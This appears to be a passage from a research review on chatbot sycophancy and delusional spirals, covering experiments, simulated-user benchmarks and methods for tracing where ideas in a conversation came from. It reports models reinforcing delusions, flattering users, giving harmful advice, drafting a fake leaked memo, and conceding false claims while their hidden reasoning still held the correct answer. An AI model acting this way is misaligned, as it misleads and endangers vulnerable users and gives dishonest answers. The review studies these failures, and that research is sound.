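In the experiment, 557 adults worked on the puzzle with a chatbot running GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds they saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot's instructions determined the next two.

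| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show sequences that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Show sequences that break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Show even numbers from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth version, told to praise participants' thinking but not which sequences to show, led 11.8% to the rule.

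People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those using the one told to confirm guesses, and people who saw random sequences found it five times as often. Every sequence from the confirming chatbot also satisfied the true rule, so, as in the simulations, it could mislead people without showing them anything false.

Some of the evidence is less clear. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences could easily be due to chance. Random sequences helped more people, but they left the group very unsure, and 16% of those participants never gave a final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition. Batista and Griffiths also had no group working without a chatbot. People who attempt the original puzzle alone mostly test examples that fit their own guess, so participants may have done no better alone than with the ordinary chatbot. The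 rise of about five points came after two new sequences in a study that took most people under six minutes, far less than Brooks's three weeks.

### Advice that brought people closer together

A larger experiment found the opposite of what one might expect from the model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or invest in stocks. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted for about three minutes with a chatbot, which by default received their leaning in the opening message.

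The standard chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap between the final choices of people leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chatbot. The gap should have widened if people had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would.

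A version of the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic raised supporting considerations 77% of the time. With this version, the gap was about the same as without a chatbot, so the added sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a certain amount of flattery, discount it, and learn from what remains. In their mathematical model, a chatbot's bias doesn't push users apart if they correctly anticipate it, much as Chandra's informed user is hard to fool. Two results fit this explanation. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, and the chatbot made answers somewhat more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. But these analyses of the cause were exploratory, and the study didn't measure how much flattery each participant expected.

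The two sets of results can be reconciled. Conlon and Schwardmann measured an average over everyday decisions, while Chandra and colleagues counted users at an extreme. Advice could improve most people's choices and still send one person in a thousand into a spiral, which a study of 1,510 people would probably miss. The study's conversations also averaged only about nine messages and each ended with a decision, so participants had little opportunity to return with a firmer opinion and have that confirmed too, which drives the spiral in the model.

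Personal and political subjects may also differ from choices about money. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent. Conlon and Schwardmann add that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that research, though models deliberately made sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes did. They also discuss an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in which people who discussed a past quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship than people who used a chatbot designed not to flatter. This comparison shows that the chatbot's manner matters,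 but not whether either group would have done better without a chatbot.

### What the model leaves out

The model shows that sycophancy *can* produce a spiral in a rational user, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. Some accounts blur this difference, such as United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, which describes a mirror that reflects the user's beliefs back, slightly amplified, "every single time". This describes only the case of π = 1, and even then half the simulated users end up believing the truth. The model also idealises the user and allows only two possible answers to her question.

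Every simulated conversation also lasts 100 rounds, because the user can't leave. Letting users leave would prevent some spirals. But if users who enjoy agreement stay longest, the conversations that continue would be the riskiest, so it isn't obvious which way this simplification biases the results.

The user also has no source except the chatbot. Brooks had others, and they ended his belief. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, consider earlier explanations of how users enter a spiral too informal, and propose an equation that includes outside evidence. It tracks H, the user's log-odds in favour of the false belief. For a user with no initial leaning, it becomes:

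rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H) − kμ

The first term is the feedback. Its strength, a, combines how much the chatbot echoes the user with how much the user likes flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards indecision, at a speed set by r. The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small but grows much faster when H is large. The last term is the pull of genuine evidence, where μ is the quality of the evidence and k is the weight the user gives it.

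Without evidence, the user returns to indecision if a is smaller than 2r. If a is larger, any slight leaning grows until she settles on one side. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, she settles at about 84% confidence. Evidence can then dislodge a false belief only if kμ exceeds about 0.33. At a = 2, kμ has to exceed about 0.90, so increasing the feedback by a third nearly triples the evidence needed. Weak corrections might therefore fail for a long time before a slightly stronger one succeeds.

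These numbers only illustrate the threshold, because Ghosh and colleagues didn't fit the equation to real conversations. Their remedy also requires evidence, and it fails if the chatbot selects that evidence to please the user, because the evidence then becomes part of the feedback and strengthens the false belief.

A more serious limitation for questions of authorship is that the chatbot in Chandra's model can endorse an opinion but can't add to it. It can't introduce anything like the Breakers in Torres's conversation or the broken encryption in Brooks's, because the user only chooses between two answers that exist from the start. The simulations therefore show what endorsement can do alone, while real chatbots also elaborate.

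The 50–50 starting point also makes it easy for the spiral to begin. Chandra and colleagues report that users who start out more confident in the truth spiral less often, though the pattern is otherwise the same. The difference would be very large for far-fetched beliefs. A user who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she has awakened a machine would need a lead of 29 confirming reports instead of 12. She would also state the belief only about once in a thousand rounds, so the chatbot would hardly ever have anything to confirm.

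Real users ask about ideas before they believe them, such as whether the chatbot ever feels trapped or whether a dead brother left something behind. The formal model leaves out such questions because its user can only state opinions. If a chatbot treats a question as an opinion to confirm, a spiral could begin with an idea that the user doesn't yet believe.

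## Tests with simulated users: does agreement grow with length?

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a user. Unlike the user in Chandra's model, it can ask questions, drop hints and react to what the chatbot writes. The origin of ideas is easier to trace than with a real person, because researchers write the simulated user's instructions and choose its first message (the seed), and the chatbot normally starts without memories or custom instructions. If a secret government programme appears in message 12 and neither the seed nor the instructions mention one, the simulated user or the chatbot introduced it during the conversation, and the transcript shows which mentioned it first.

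After the first message, however, the simulated user's messages are unscripted. They depend on its own training and tendency to agree, so the same seed can lead to quite different conversations.

### Spiral-Bench

Sam Paech, an independent researcher, published the best-known test of this kind, Spiral-Bench, in 2025. It has 30 seed prompts in six groups: mania and psychosis, conspiracies, AI consciousness, theory development, intellectual exploration and "spiral tropes", such as resonance between user and machine. Each conversation lasts 20 turns, with one message from each side per turn. GPT-5 grades the chatbot's replies for nine behaviours, including pushback, sycophancy, escalation, claims of consciousness and delusion reinforcement.

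*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for its simulated user. The user plays a "seeker" who trusts the chatbot and latches onto ideas. It may let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but it "should not be the primary instigator".

This instruction makes the test useful for studying where ideas originate. In one seed, the user remarks that the brain makes its own magnetic fields and that nobody discusses what they might be for, which is a reasonable thing to wonder. If the conversation has reached telepathy ten turns later, the chatbot probably did most of the leading, provided the simulated user followed its instructions. Other seeds already contain the belief. In one, the user announces "I AM THE AXIS" and asks about scheduling tasks for the five minutes when the clocks line up. The chatbot can endorse that belief or add to it,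 but it can't be the source because the user stated it first.

The grader applies the label "delusion reinforcement" both when a chatbot treats a delusional premise as true and when it introduces pseudoscience of its own, so the scores don't distinguish between the two. To count the chatbot's additions, someone would have to go back to the transcripts and label the two cases separately.

The benchmark combines the grades into a safety score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 led the launch results with 87, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 came last with 22.4, after giving advice such as "Lick a battery → ground the signal". These scores from the summer of 2025 are now out of date, but a 65-point gap between models available at the same time suggests that developers had a good deal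 of control over the behaviour.

### ChatGPT in the app and through the programming interface

Automated tests usually reach a chatbot through its application programming interface (API), a connection meant for software, while most people use the app or the website. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether this difference matters, using 14 of the Spiral-Bench seeds. They ran each seed with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT's chat interface and through the API, making 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the chat interface, research assistants copied every message by hand between ChatGPT and the simulated user. They used temporary chats so that nothing carried over between conversations.

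Two human graders and a GPT-5 grader marked each reply for four negative and four positive behaviours. They scored each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong), and a reply could contain several. The table gives the human graders' average total per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
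| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| **All negative behaviours** | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| **All positive behaviours** | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

In the app, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for negative behaviours, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference in positive behaviours was within the margin of error. GPT-5 therefore reinforced delusions much less, but it didn't clearly do more to counter them.

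Kirgis and colleagues also report that GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. This slightly overstates the rate, because their figure of 0.78 is weighted by strength, so there were at most 0.78 instances per reply, and probably fewer. The two human graders agreed poorly about which replies were sycophantic (kappa 0.20) but well about referrals to help (0.73). The main comparisons came out the same whichever grader the researchers used.

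GPT-4o did much worse through the API than in the app. Its negative score was 1.7 times as high, and its score for referring users to help was one-fortieth as high. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. OpenAI describes both API versions as the models that ChatGPT uses, so the difference probably comes from something outside the model, such as hidden instructions, safety filters or a system that passes sensitive conversations to another model.

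This affects developers' own figures too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a report on the testing of a later model, states that the company runs its evaluations on the base model, without system-level safeguards. That is a sensible way to check whether the model is safe by itself, but it doesn't show how the product behaves.

### What changed over 20 turns

GPT-4o began fairly well in the app. Its referrals to help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined. One research assistant noted that it calmed things down for about five turns, even recommending professional help, and then "suddenly after around turn 7" began to escalate. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were close on delusion reinforcement and escalation in the first few turns but far apart in the second half. The API version of GPT-4o was bad from the start, and the app version was just as bad after about 15 turns, so whatever made the app more cautious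 seems to have worn off.

GPT-5 made few referrals at first and more as the conversation went on. The two models' referral scores in the app were almost identical when averaged over whole conversations, at 0.81 and 0.85. But GPT-4o recommended help mainly before the user's ideas had developed, while GPT-5 did so mainly afterwards, when the user was more likely to need it.

The results also varied by subject. GPT-4o's negative behaviours outweighed its positive ones in all five conspiracy conversations, but in at most two of the five about mania or psychosis. In open-ended intellectual conversations, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o. This last result comes from at most four seeds, but Allan Brooks's discovery began in this kind of conversation.

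In the conspiracy conversations, GPT-4o also kept offering the user more material. In one about vaccines, it proposed writing a fictional "whistleblower memo" about mishandled vials. It labelled the memo as fiction, but its next message praised the result, saying it "looks and reads like a real internal leak", and offered to add a fake official denial. A user who was already suspicious would then have had a document that looked like evidence.

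### The same name two months later

Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with Spiral-Bench's mid-August results for the same 14 seeds. GPT-5 graded both sets. GPT-4o's results were about the same, but GPT-5's reversed. Its negative score was roughly ten times its positive score in August, while its positive score was higher by a similar factor in October.

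GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in method is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI had most likely replaced the model behind the API address the researchers used, which it says points to whichever version of GPT-5 is currently in ChatGPT. The August results also differ sharply from those of the "GPT-5" that topped Spiral-Bench with 87. OpenAI offered a separate GPT-5 for business and coding customers, so the two results may belong to different models that shared a name, and a safety score is hard to interpret without the exact version and date.

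### Delusional language over 34 turns

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, measured the simulated user's language, whereas the audit graded the chatbot's replies. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in communities about paranoia, hearing voices, feelings of unreality and similar experiences. Their comparison group came from communities about topics like cooking, physics and home repairs. For each person, they gave a small model five of their old posts and told it to reply in that person's style. The simulated user then talked with GPT-5 or with a small Llama or Qwen model for 34 turns, which in the published examples means 17 messages from each side.

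They built their measure, DelusionScore, in four steps:

1. They collected 1,500 posts from the delusion-related communities and 1,500 from the ordinary ones.
2. Software turned each post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning.
3. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from those numbers which kind of community a post came from.
4. They applied the classifier to the messages in the simulated conversations. The score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a message resembles the delusion-related posts.

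With GPT-5 as the chatbot, the first group's scores averaged 0.75 and rose by 0.021 per turn, while the comparison group's averaged 0.37 and fell by 0.013. The results for Llama and Qwen were nearly the same. Scores rose fastest in conversations about whether reality was real. When the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score before each reply, the scores fell instead, so the rise depended on how the chatbot answered.

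For these figures, the researchers matched the two groups on past activity and writing style. Without matching, GPT-5 showed no rise (a slope of −0.001), while Llama's slope was still 0.014. The unmatched scores were higher on average, which left them less room to rise. Even so, a trend that disappears when the comparison group changes is not very reliable, since matching shouldn't change the conversations themselves.

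The classifier behind DelusionScore learned to tell communities apart, so the score may reflect the subject of a message as much as any delusion in it. In two published examples, an ordinary user's opening remark, "He got himself a fat paycheck", scored 0.45, while a message from a user in the delusion-related group, about imagining a life "that feels more real than this one", scored 0.42. DelusionScore matched hand ratings by two of the researchers about three-quarters of the time.

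The second of those conversations also shows that DelusionScore doesn't identify who introduced an idea. The user imagined running a café called The Belonging Bean, and the score rose unevenly from 0.42 to 0.90 over 17 messages. GPT-5's first reply suggested that such visions can be "your inner truth trying to surface". The user was the first to write that the café felt "remembered" rather than imagined, and GPT-5 agreed. The score also can't distinguish a growing belief from shared fiction, and by the middle of this conversation the user and GPT-5 were writing scenes set in the café. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims for the score and describe their conversations as stress tests.

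### Twenty-five turns of argument

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long four commercial models from 2026 would stick to a correct answer. The simulated user asks a question with a false assumption built in, then disputes the correction for up to 25 turns. Each time, it must make a new argument, using one of 23 fallacies or plain disagreement, and it may never concede. A model counts as having collapsed when it asserts the false claim in its own voice, without conditions. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but collapsed on the twelfth turn.

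On 100 such questions, between 25% and 51% of conversations ended in collapse within five turns, and between 65% and 97% within 25. These figures are cumulative and can only go up, so the increase is not by itself strong evidence that sycophancy grows with length. A model with a fixed 5% chance of giving in at every turn would collapse in 23% of conversations within five turns and 72% within 25, compared with 25% and 65% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

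To look for drift, we need the risk among the conversations that have survived so far. The next table shows this risk, which we calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% | 74% |
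| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% | 97% |

The risk rises markedly only for Gemini, between the first five turns and the next five, and after turn 10 it falls for every model. (The first column includes a few questions that the model got wrong before any argument, and the last columns for DeepSeek and Gemini rest on ten conversations or fewer.) The decline doesn't prove that models become firmer, because the questions on which they were weakest dropped out first. SPINE is good evidence that a persistent user will eventually get agreement from these models, but not that each further turn makes a model more willing to agree.

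The models did better with 100 questions that took a stereotype for granted. Within 25 turns, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 20% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 on 21%, DeepSeek on 55% and Gemini on 62%. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training explicitly penalises endorsing stereotypes, but no comparable training teaches models to defend ordinary facts, such as those about traffic lights.

Three of the four models also show some of their reasoning. When they gave in on a factual question, the reasoning still contained the correct answer 83% of the time for DeepSeek and Gemini, and 50% for Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply omitted it. Fact-checking tools wouldn't help much with this kind of failure, because the model already had the correct information.

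The model weakened its position after 44% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20–26% for other tactics. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering.

### Premises that go unchallenged

A user in a spiral often doesn't argue for the false belief, but mentions it in passing while writing about something else. To test this, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, built pairs of 16-turn conversations. In both conversations, the same invented person becomes increasingly distressed on a fixed schedule. In one, the person also has the delusion that the chatbot is sentient, that they have a spiritual mission, or that the chatbot is their exclusive emotional partner. By the last four turns, the person is at risk of harming themselves or somebody else, and a safe reply would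 direct them to professional or personal support.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 affirmed or ignored the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to the deluded users, and almost always recommended support in their final replies. The rate was much higher for the open models, which anyone can download and run: 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for three smaller models. One of these smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, recommended support in only 8% of its final replies to users with a delusion, compared with 37% for users without one.

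The weaker models recognised the distress. When the researchers asked them directly to rate it, these models gave the highest rating nearly as often with a delusion present as without one. But they adopted the different meaning that the delusion gave to the behaviour. When a simulated student wrote that he hadn't been to the dining hall for weeks and ate alone in the dark while talking to the chatbot, Qwen3-30B replied, "That's not isolation. That's *intention*."

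Aquilina and colleagues think such replies build up "narrative debt", meaning that each premise the chatbot leaves unchallenged makes it harder to step outside the story later. To test this, they had GPT-5.4 mark the replies in 50 pairs of conversations for three kinds of sycophancy, and counted how many replies in a row had accepted the user's premises. In conversations with a delusion, the chatbot recommended support less often after longer runs of acceptance (correlation −0.44). In conversations without one, it did so slightly more often (+0.26). After four or more accepting replies in a row, it recommended support 24% of the time when there was a delusion and 60% when there wasn't. Runs of emotional validation lowered the rate about equally in both kinds of conversation, so warmth alone doesn't explain the difference.

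The idea is plausible and resembles the flywheel that Mehta and colleagues described in real users' logs. However, the correlation pools six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude rarely accept delusions and almost always recommend support, while OLMo often accepts them and rarely recommends it. At least part of the −0.44 therefore probably reflects differences between models. Separate correlations for each model would show how much of the relationship remains within models.

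### Where drift appears

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tracked turn-by-turn changes in eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. Its simulated users grew more attached to the chatbot over up to 12 turns. The study is more about attachment than false belief, but one of its scales measures whether the chatbot accepts claims that it has a mind or a lasting identity, as "awakened" chatbots do. The scale runs from 0 (maintaining a boundary) to 3 (active encouragement).

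When the simulated users applied every kind of pressure at once, Gemini 3 Flash's score on that scale rose by 0.34 per turn and Grok 4.1 Fast's by 0.29. The scores of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by 0.01 or less per turn. Gemini eventually told Ray, a simulated widower, that he was "never 'gone' from my perspective". Despite its nearly flat average, GPT-5 had some bad conversations in which it reached a score of 2, which neither Claude model ever did.

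The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the differences between them. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order. But they disagreed in 10 of 24 tests of whether a given kind of pressure had raised a given model's score. Claude gave the lowest score to 52% of replies, and GPT-5.2 to 9%.

So sycophantic drift varies by model. In these tests it appeared in GPT-4o in the app, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models mostly held steady, and GPT-5 in the app and Claude Haiku 4.5 offered help more often as the user got worse. The main exception was in SPINE, where GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave way to most users who kept arguing about facts. Most of the models tested already have newer versions, which may behave differently, as GPT-5 did after two months.

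Even where a score rises, conversation length may not be the cause. The simulated users in Singh's study grow more attached with every turn, and those in Aquilina's grow more distressed. A model with a fixed tendency to match the user's tone would score higher at turn 12 than at turn 2 because the user's messages had become more extreme. To separate the effect of length from the effect of more extreme messages, a test would have to give the model the same message early and late in a conversation.

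### How much depends on the simulated user

The five tests used very different users.

| Test | Model playing the user | How it behaves | When the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench and Kirgis and colleagues | Kimi K2 | Trusting, and willing to be led | After 20 turns |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Imitates a Reddit user from five posts | After 34 turns |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Confidently mistaken, and never concedes | At collapse, or after 25 turns |
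| Aquilina and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Grows more distressed on a schedule | After 16 turns |
| Singh and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grows more attached even if the chatbot resists | At firm refusal or full acceptance, or after 12 turns |

Tang and colleagues varied the simulated user while keeping DeepSeek V4 Pro as the chatbot. DeepSeek collapsed on 50% of factual questions within five turns with their standard adaptive user, but on 20% when the user's objections were written in advance. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 played the adaptive user, DeepSeek collapsed on 75% of questions within 25 turns, compared with 92% with the standard user. The collapse rate therefore depends on the simulated user as well as the chatbot.

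The same model can do well or badly depending on the simulated user's character. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in the post's own test. According to Singh and colleagues, all nine characters in that test had psychotic delusions. Models may recognise a plainly ill user more easily than a curious one who drifts into strange ideas. GPT-4o's better record with mania than with conspiracies fits this explanation. If it is right, tests with obviously deluded users will miss conversations like Brooks's, which began with a sensible question about pi.

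Simulated users also do things that real people wouldn't. Spiral-Bench forbids its user to end the conversation. In one of the Princeton audit's conversations, GPT-5 eventually persuaded the user to call a crisis line. The user then kept typing, reporting an ambulance ride and arrival at the hospital, and GPT-5 responded approvingly. Kirgis and colleagues present this as a sign that the chatbot has a poor grasp of reality, which it is, but the rule against ending the conversation probably caused the odd situation. They also acknowledge that they hadn't calibrated their simulated user against real conversations.

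The tests are also very short. The longest conversations, in an extra check by Shimgekar and colleagues, had 50 turns, while Brooks's had more than 5,000 exchanges. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour rose by about four percentage points for every 100 messages of earlier conversation. At that rate, it would rise by less than two points over 20 turns, too little for an audit with 14 conversations per model to detect. A model that shows no change over 20 turns could still change a lot over a conversation lasting three weeks.

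## Replaying a conversation with parts removed

Tests with simulated users show how a model tends to behave, but not where the ideas in one real transcript came from. Someone whose chatbot wrote "you woke me" may want to know whether it would have written that if they had asked different questions. They can test this most directly by rerunning the conversation without their hints, which is the closest equivalent to a message-passing test for a chatbot.

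### Four steps for one transcript

1. Search the full log for the earliest message that contains the idea, in any wording, and note who wrote it.
2. Open a new chat with memory and custom instructions switched off, and ask about the idea in neutral words. Do this many times.
3. Go back to the original conversation, delete the user's seed or replace it with something neutral, and have the model write many new replies.
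4. Do the same with the model's own earlier replies.

The fresh session in step 2 shows how often the model produces the idea without help from the conversation. The result depends a good deal on how the question is worded. "Can talking to one person change a language model?" is fairly neutral, but "Did I wake you?" suggests that the model has awakened, and "This is all nonsense, isn't it?" suggests that it hasn't. If awakened beings turned up in 40 of 100 fresh chats, the user's hints were hardly necessary. If none turned up, something in the long conversation must have contributed, but a fresh session can't show which part because it removes everything. A sober answer in a fresh session also doesn't show what the model would write in the middle of a spiral, since models often criticise a claim in isolation but affirm it in conversation.

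Step 3 is to find the part of the conversation that mattered. Deleting a message leaves the next reply with nothing to answer, so it is often better to replace the message with something harmless. Retracting a claim is a different test, because the claim stays in the context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tests these approaches separately, using false claims about multiple-choice questions. In one condition the user retracts the claim, in another the researchers delete the history, and in a third they replace it with a neutral summary.

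Another option is to change a single message. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), researchers rewrote one message from a real user, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and compared the assistant's next reply with and without the change. The replies shifted in the predicted direction for four models from three companies. The researchers chose this method because fully simulated conversations had turned out differently from human ones.

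### An invented example

The invented transcript about the trapped machine shows how the counting works. The user asks whether the chatbot ever feels trapped (message 1), writes that they can tell someone is in there (message 3), and asks whether it was like this before the two of them talked (message 5). The chatbot then answers "you woke me" (message 6).

Suppose a researcher replaces messages 1 and 3 with a question about how chatbots work and a thank-you, but keeps message 5. The researcher runs the original and the edited version 100 times each, and the model writes all its replies afresh. Readers who don't know which version they are looking at count the final replies that claim an awakening. They find 62 in 100 with the user's hints and 9 in 100 without. (These counts, like all the others in this example, are invented.)

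The hints raised the rate by 53 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so roughly 53 of the 62 awakening claims, or 85%, depended on them. The other nine would probably have appeared anyway, helped by message 5, which still suggests that something had changed.

This doesn't make the user the author of those 53 claims. The hints never mentioned waking, and with another model the same hints might have led to 5 claims instead of 62. The count measures how much this model's reply depended on these messages, so the model can still be at fault when the user's contribution is large.

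### Removing the model's own replies

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to the chatbot's side. It took recorded conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task, such as a maths problem or a database query, bit by bit, and replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations, the average score for the final answer rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change made 303 of 595 failed conversations succeed and 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail.

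In a second experiment, they replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite everything after it, keeping the user's messages the same. Of 237 conversations that had gone wrong, 63.7% contained at least one reply where replacing it improved the final score. Most individual replies made no difference, and a reply's distance from the end hardly mattered. The message just before a strange one is therefore not necessarily responsible for the spiral.

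These figures compare edited reruns with recordings of conversations selected because they had failed. Some of those conversations would succeed on a second try even with nothing removed. As a check, Li and colleagues reran 40 conversations from one model both with and without the edits. Replacing a single reply still helped, by 0.085 on average.

Anyone replaying a spiral also needs to rerun the unedited conversation as a control, because people tend to save transcripts that contain something extraordinary, which may not recur on a second try. The unedited GPT-4o rerun by Moore and colleagues showed how much can change even when nothing is removed.

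In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from public chat logs and replaced each of the chatbot's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary. The next reply was often as good as before or better. About 36% of users' later messages needed no history. Sometimes the history made replies worse. In one conversation, a user switched from one data-analysis method to another, and the model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from its earlier code. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed from the context.

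Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. A chatbot that carries a hidden person from one reply to the next may be doing much the same thing, which would fit the strong self-consistency that Mehta and colleagues measured in real users' logs.

### When two parts hide one another

Removing one part of a conversation at a time can be very misleading if two parts are each enough to produce the reply. In the invented transcript, the hidden someone appears in both the user's hints (messages 1 and 3) and the model's replies to them (messages 2 and 4). The problem can arise here if the researcher keeps the recorded replies or replaces them with neutral text, instead of having the model write new ones.

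| User's hints | Model's earlier replies | Awakening claims per 100 final replies (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 62 |
| Kept | Replaced | 58 |
| Replaced | Kept | 55 |
| Replaced | Replaced | 9 |

Replacing both the hints and the model's replies lowers the count by 53, but replacing only the hints lowers it by 7, and replacing only the model's replies lowers it by 4. With 100 replies per version, the two smaller drops could easily be chance. Either part alone is enough to keep the count high, so a researcher who only replaced one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

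Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the credit by averaging over every order in which someone could remove the parts. Here there are two orders:

- If the hints go first, removing them costs 7 claims (62 to 55), and removing the replies then costs 46 (55 to 9).
- If the replies go first, removing them costs 4 claims (62 to 58), and removing the hints then costs 49 (58 to 9).

The hints' share is the average of 7 and 49, which is 28. The replies' share is the average of 46 and 4, which is 25. The shares add up to the whole effect of 53. The number of orders grows very fast as parts are added (ten messages can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways), so researchers usually estimate the averages from a sample of orders.

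Shapley values don't account for the model having written messages 2 and 4 in answer to the user's hints. When the researcher removed the hints and let the model answer afresh, the count fell to 9, so this method attributes the full 53 to the hints. The split between 28 and 25 describes how the text in the context influenced the model's last reply, and could help a developer decide whether to keep old replies there. The figure of 53 is more useful to a user who wonders whether they steered the chatbot.

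### Scoring every sentence

Trying every combination is easy with two parts but impossible with a hundred sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper method:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, giving each part a 50% chance of staying.
3. Calculate how probable the original statement is, given what remains. The model doesn't have to write anything new for this.
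4. Repeat with other random selections, then fit a linear model to the results:

log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is 1 if a part stayed and 0 if it didn't, and the weight w is that part's score. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random selections were enough. A small number can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the fitting method sets most of the other weights to zero. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in a document, the instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

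If we treat the invented counts as probabilities, the fitted weights are about 1.46 for the user's hints and 1.34 for the model's replies. The split is nearly the same as before because, with only two parts, the weights are Shapley values measured in log-odds. With more parts, the two methods can differ. But the linear model fits badly. It predicts 75 awakening claims with both parts present and 43 with only the hints, whereas the counts were 62 and 58.

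Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem when several parts contain the same information, and suggest checking the model's predictions on some selections that weren't used to fit it. A long spiral may repeat its central idea hundreds of times, so it is close to the worst case for this method.

The method also scores only exact words. Without the hints, the model might write "I was asleep until you came". A reader would count that as an awakening claim, but it doesn't make "you woke me" any more probable. Removing a sentence can also change what nearby sentences mean. Without message 3, "like this" in message 5 no longer refers to someone hidden.

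### Tracing an idea through several replies

A statement can also depend on its source indirectly. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990, and then that he is 34, the age comes from the model's previous sentence, and the method may not attribute it to the original document. "You woke me" may draw on the model's message 4, which drew on the user's message 3.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces such chains backwards. The software finds the few earlier messages that most influenced a statement. If the chatbot wrote one of them, the software repeats the search from that message until it reaches a user's message or the developer's instructions. In tests on conversations with AI agents about tasks such as travel bookings, a single search found 11–38% of the original sources, and repeated searches found 82–94%. The software needs only the transcript, so it can use an open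 model to trace a conversation that a closed model wrote.

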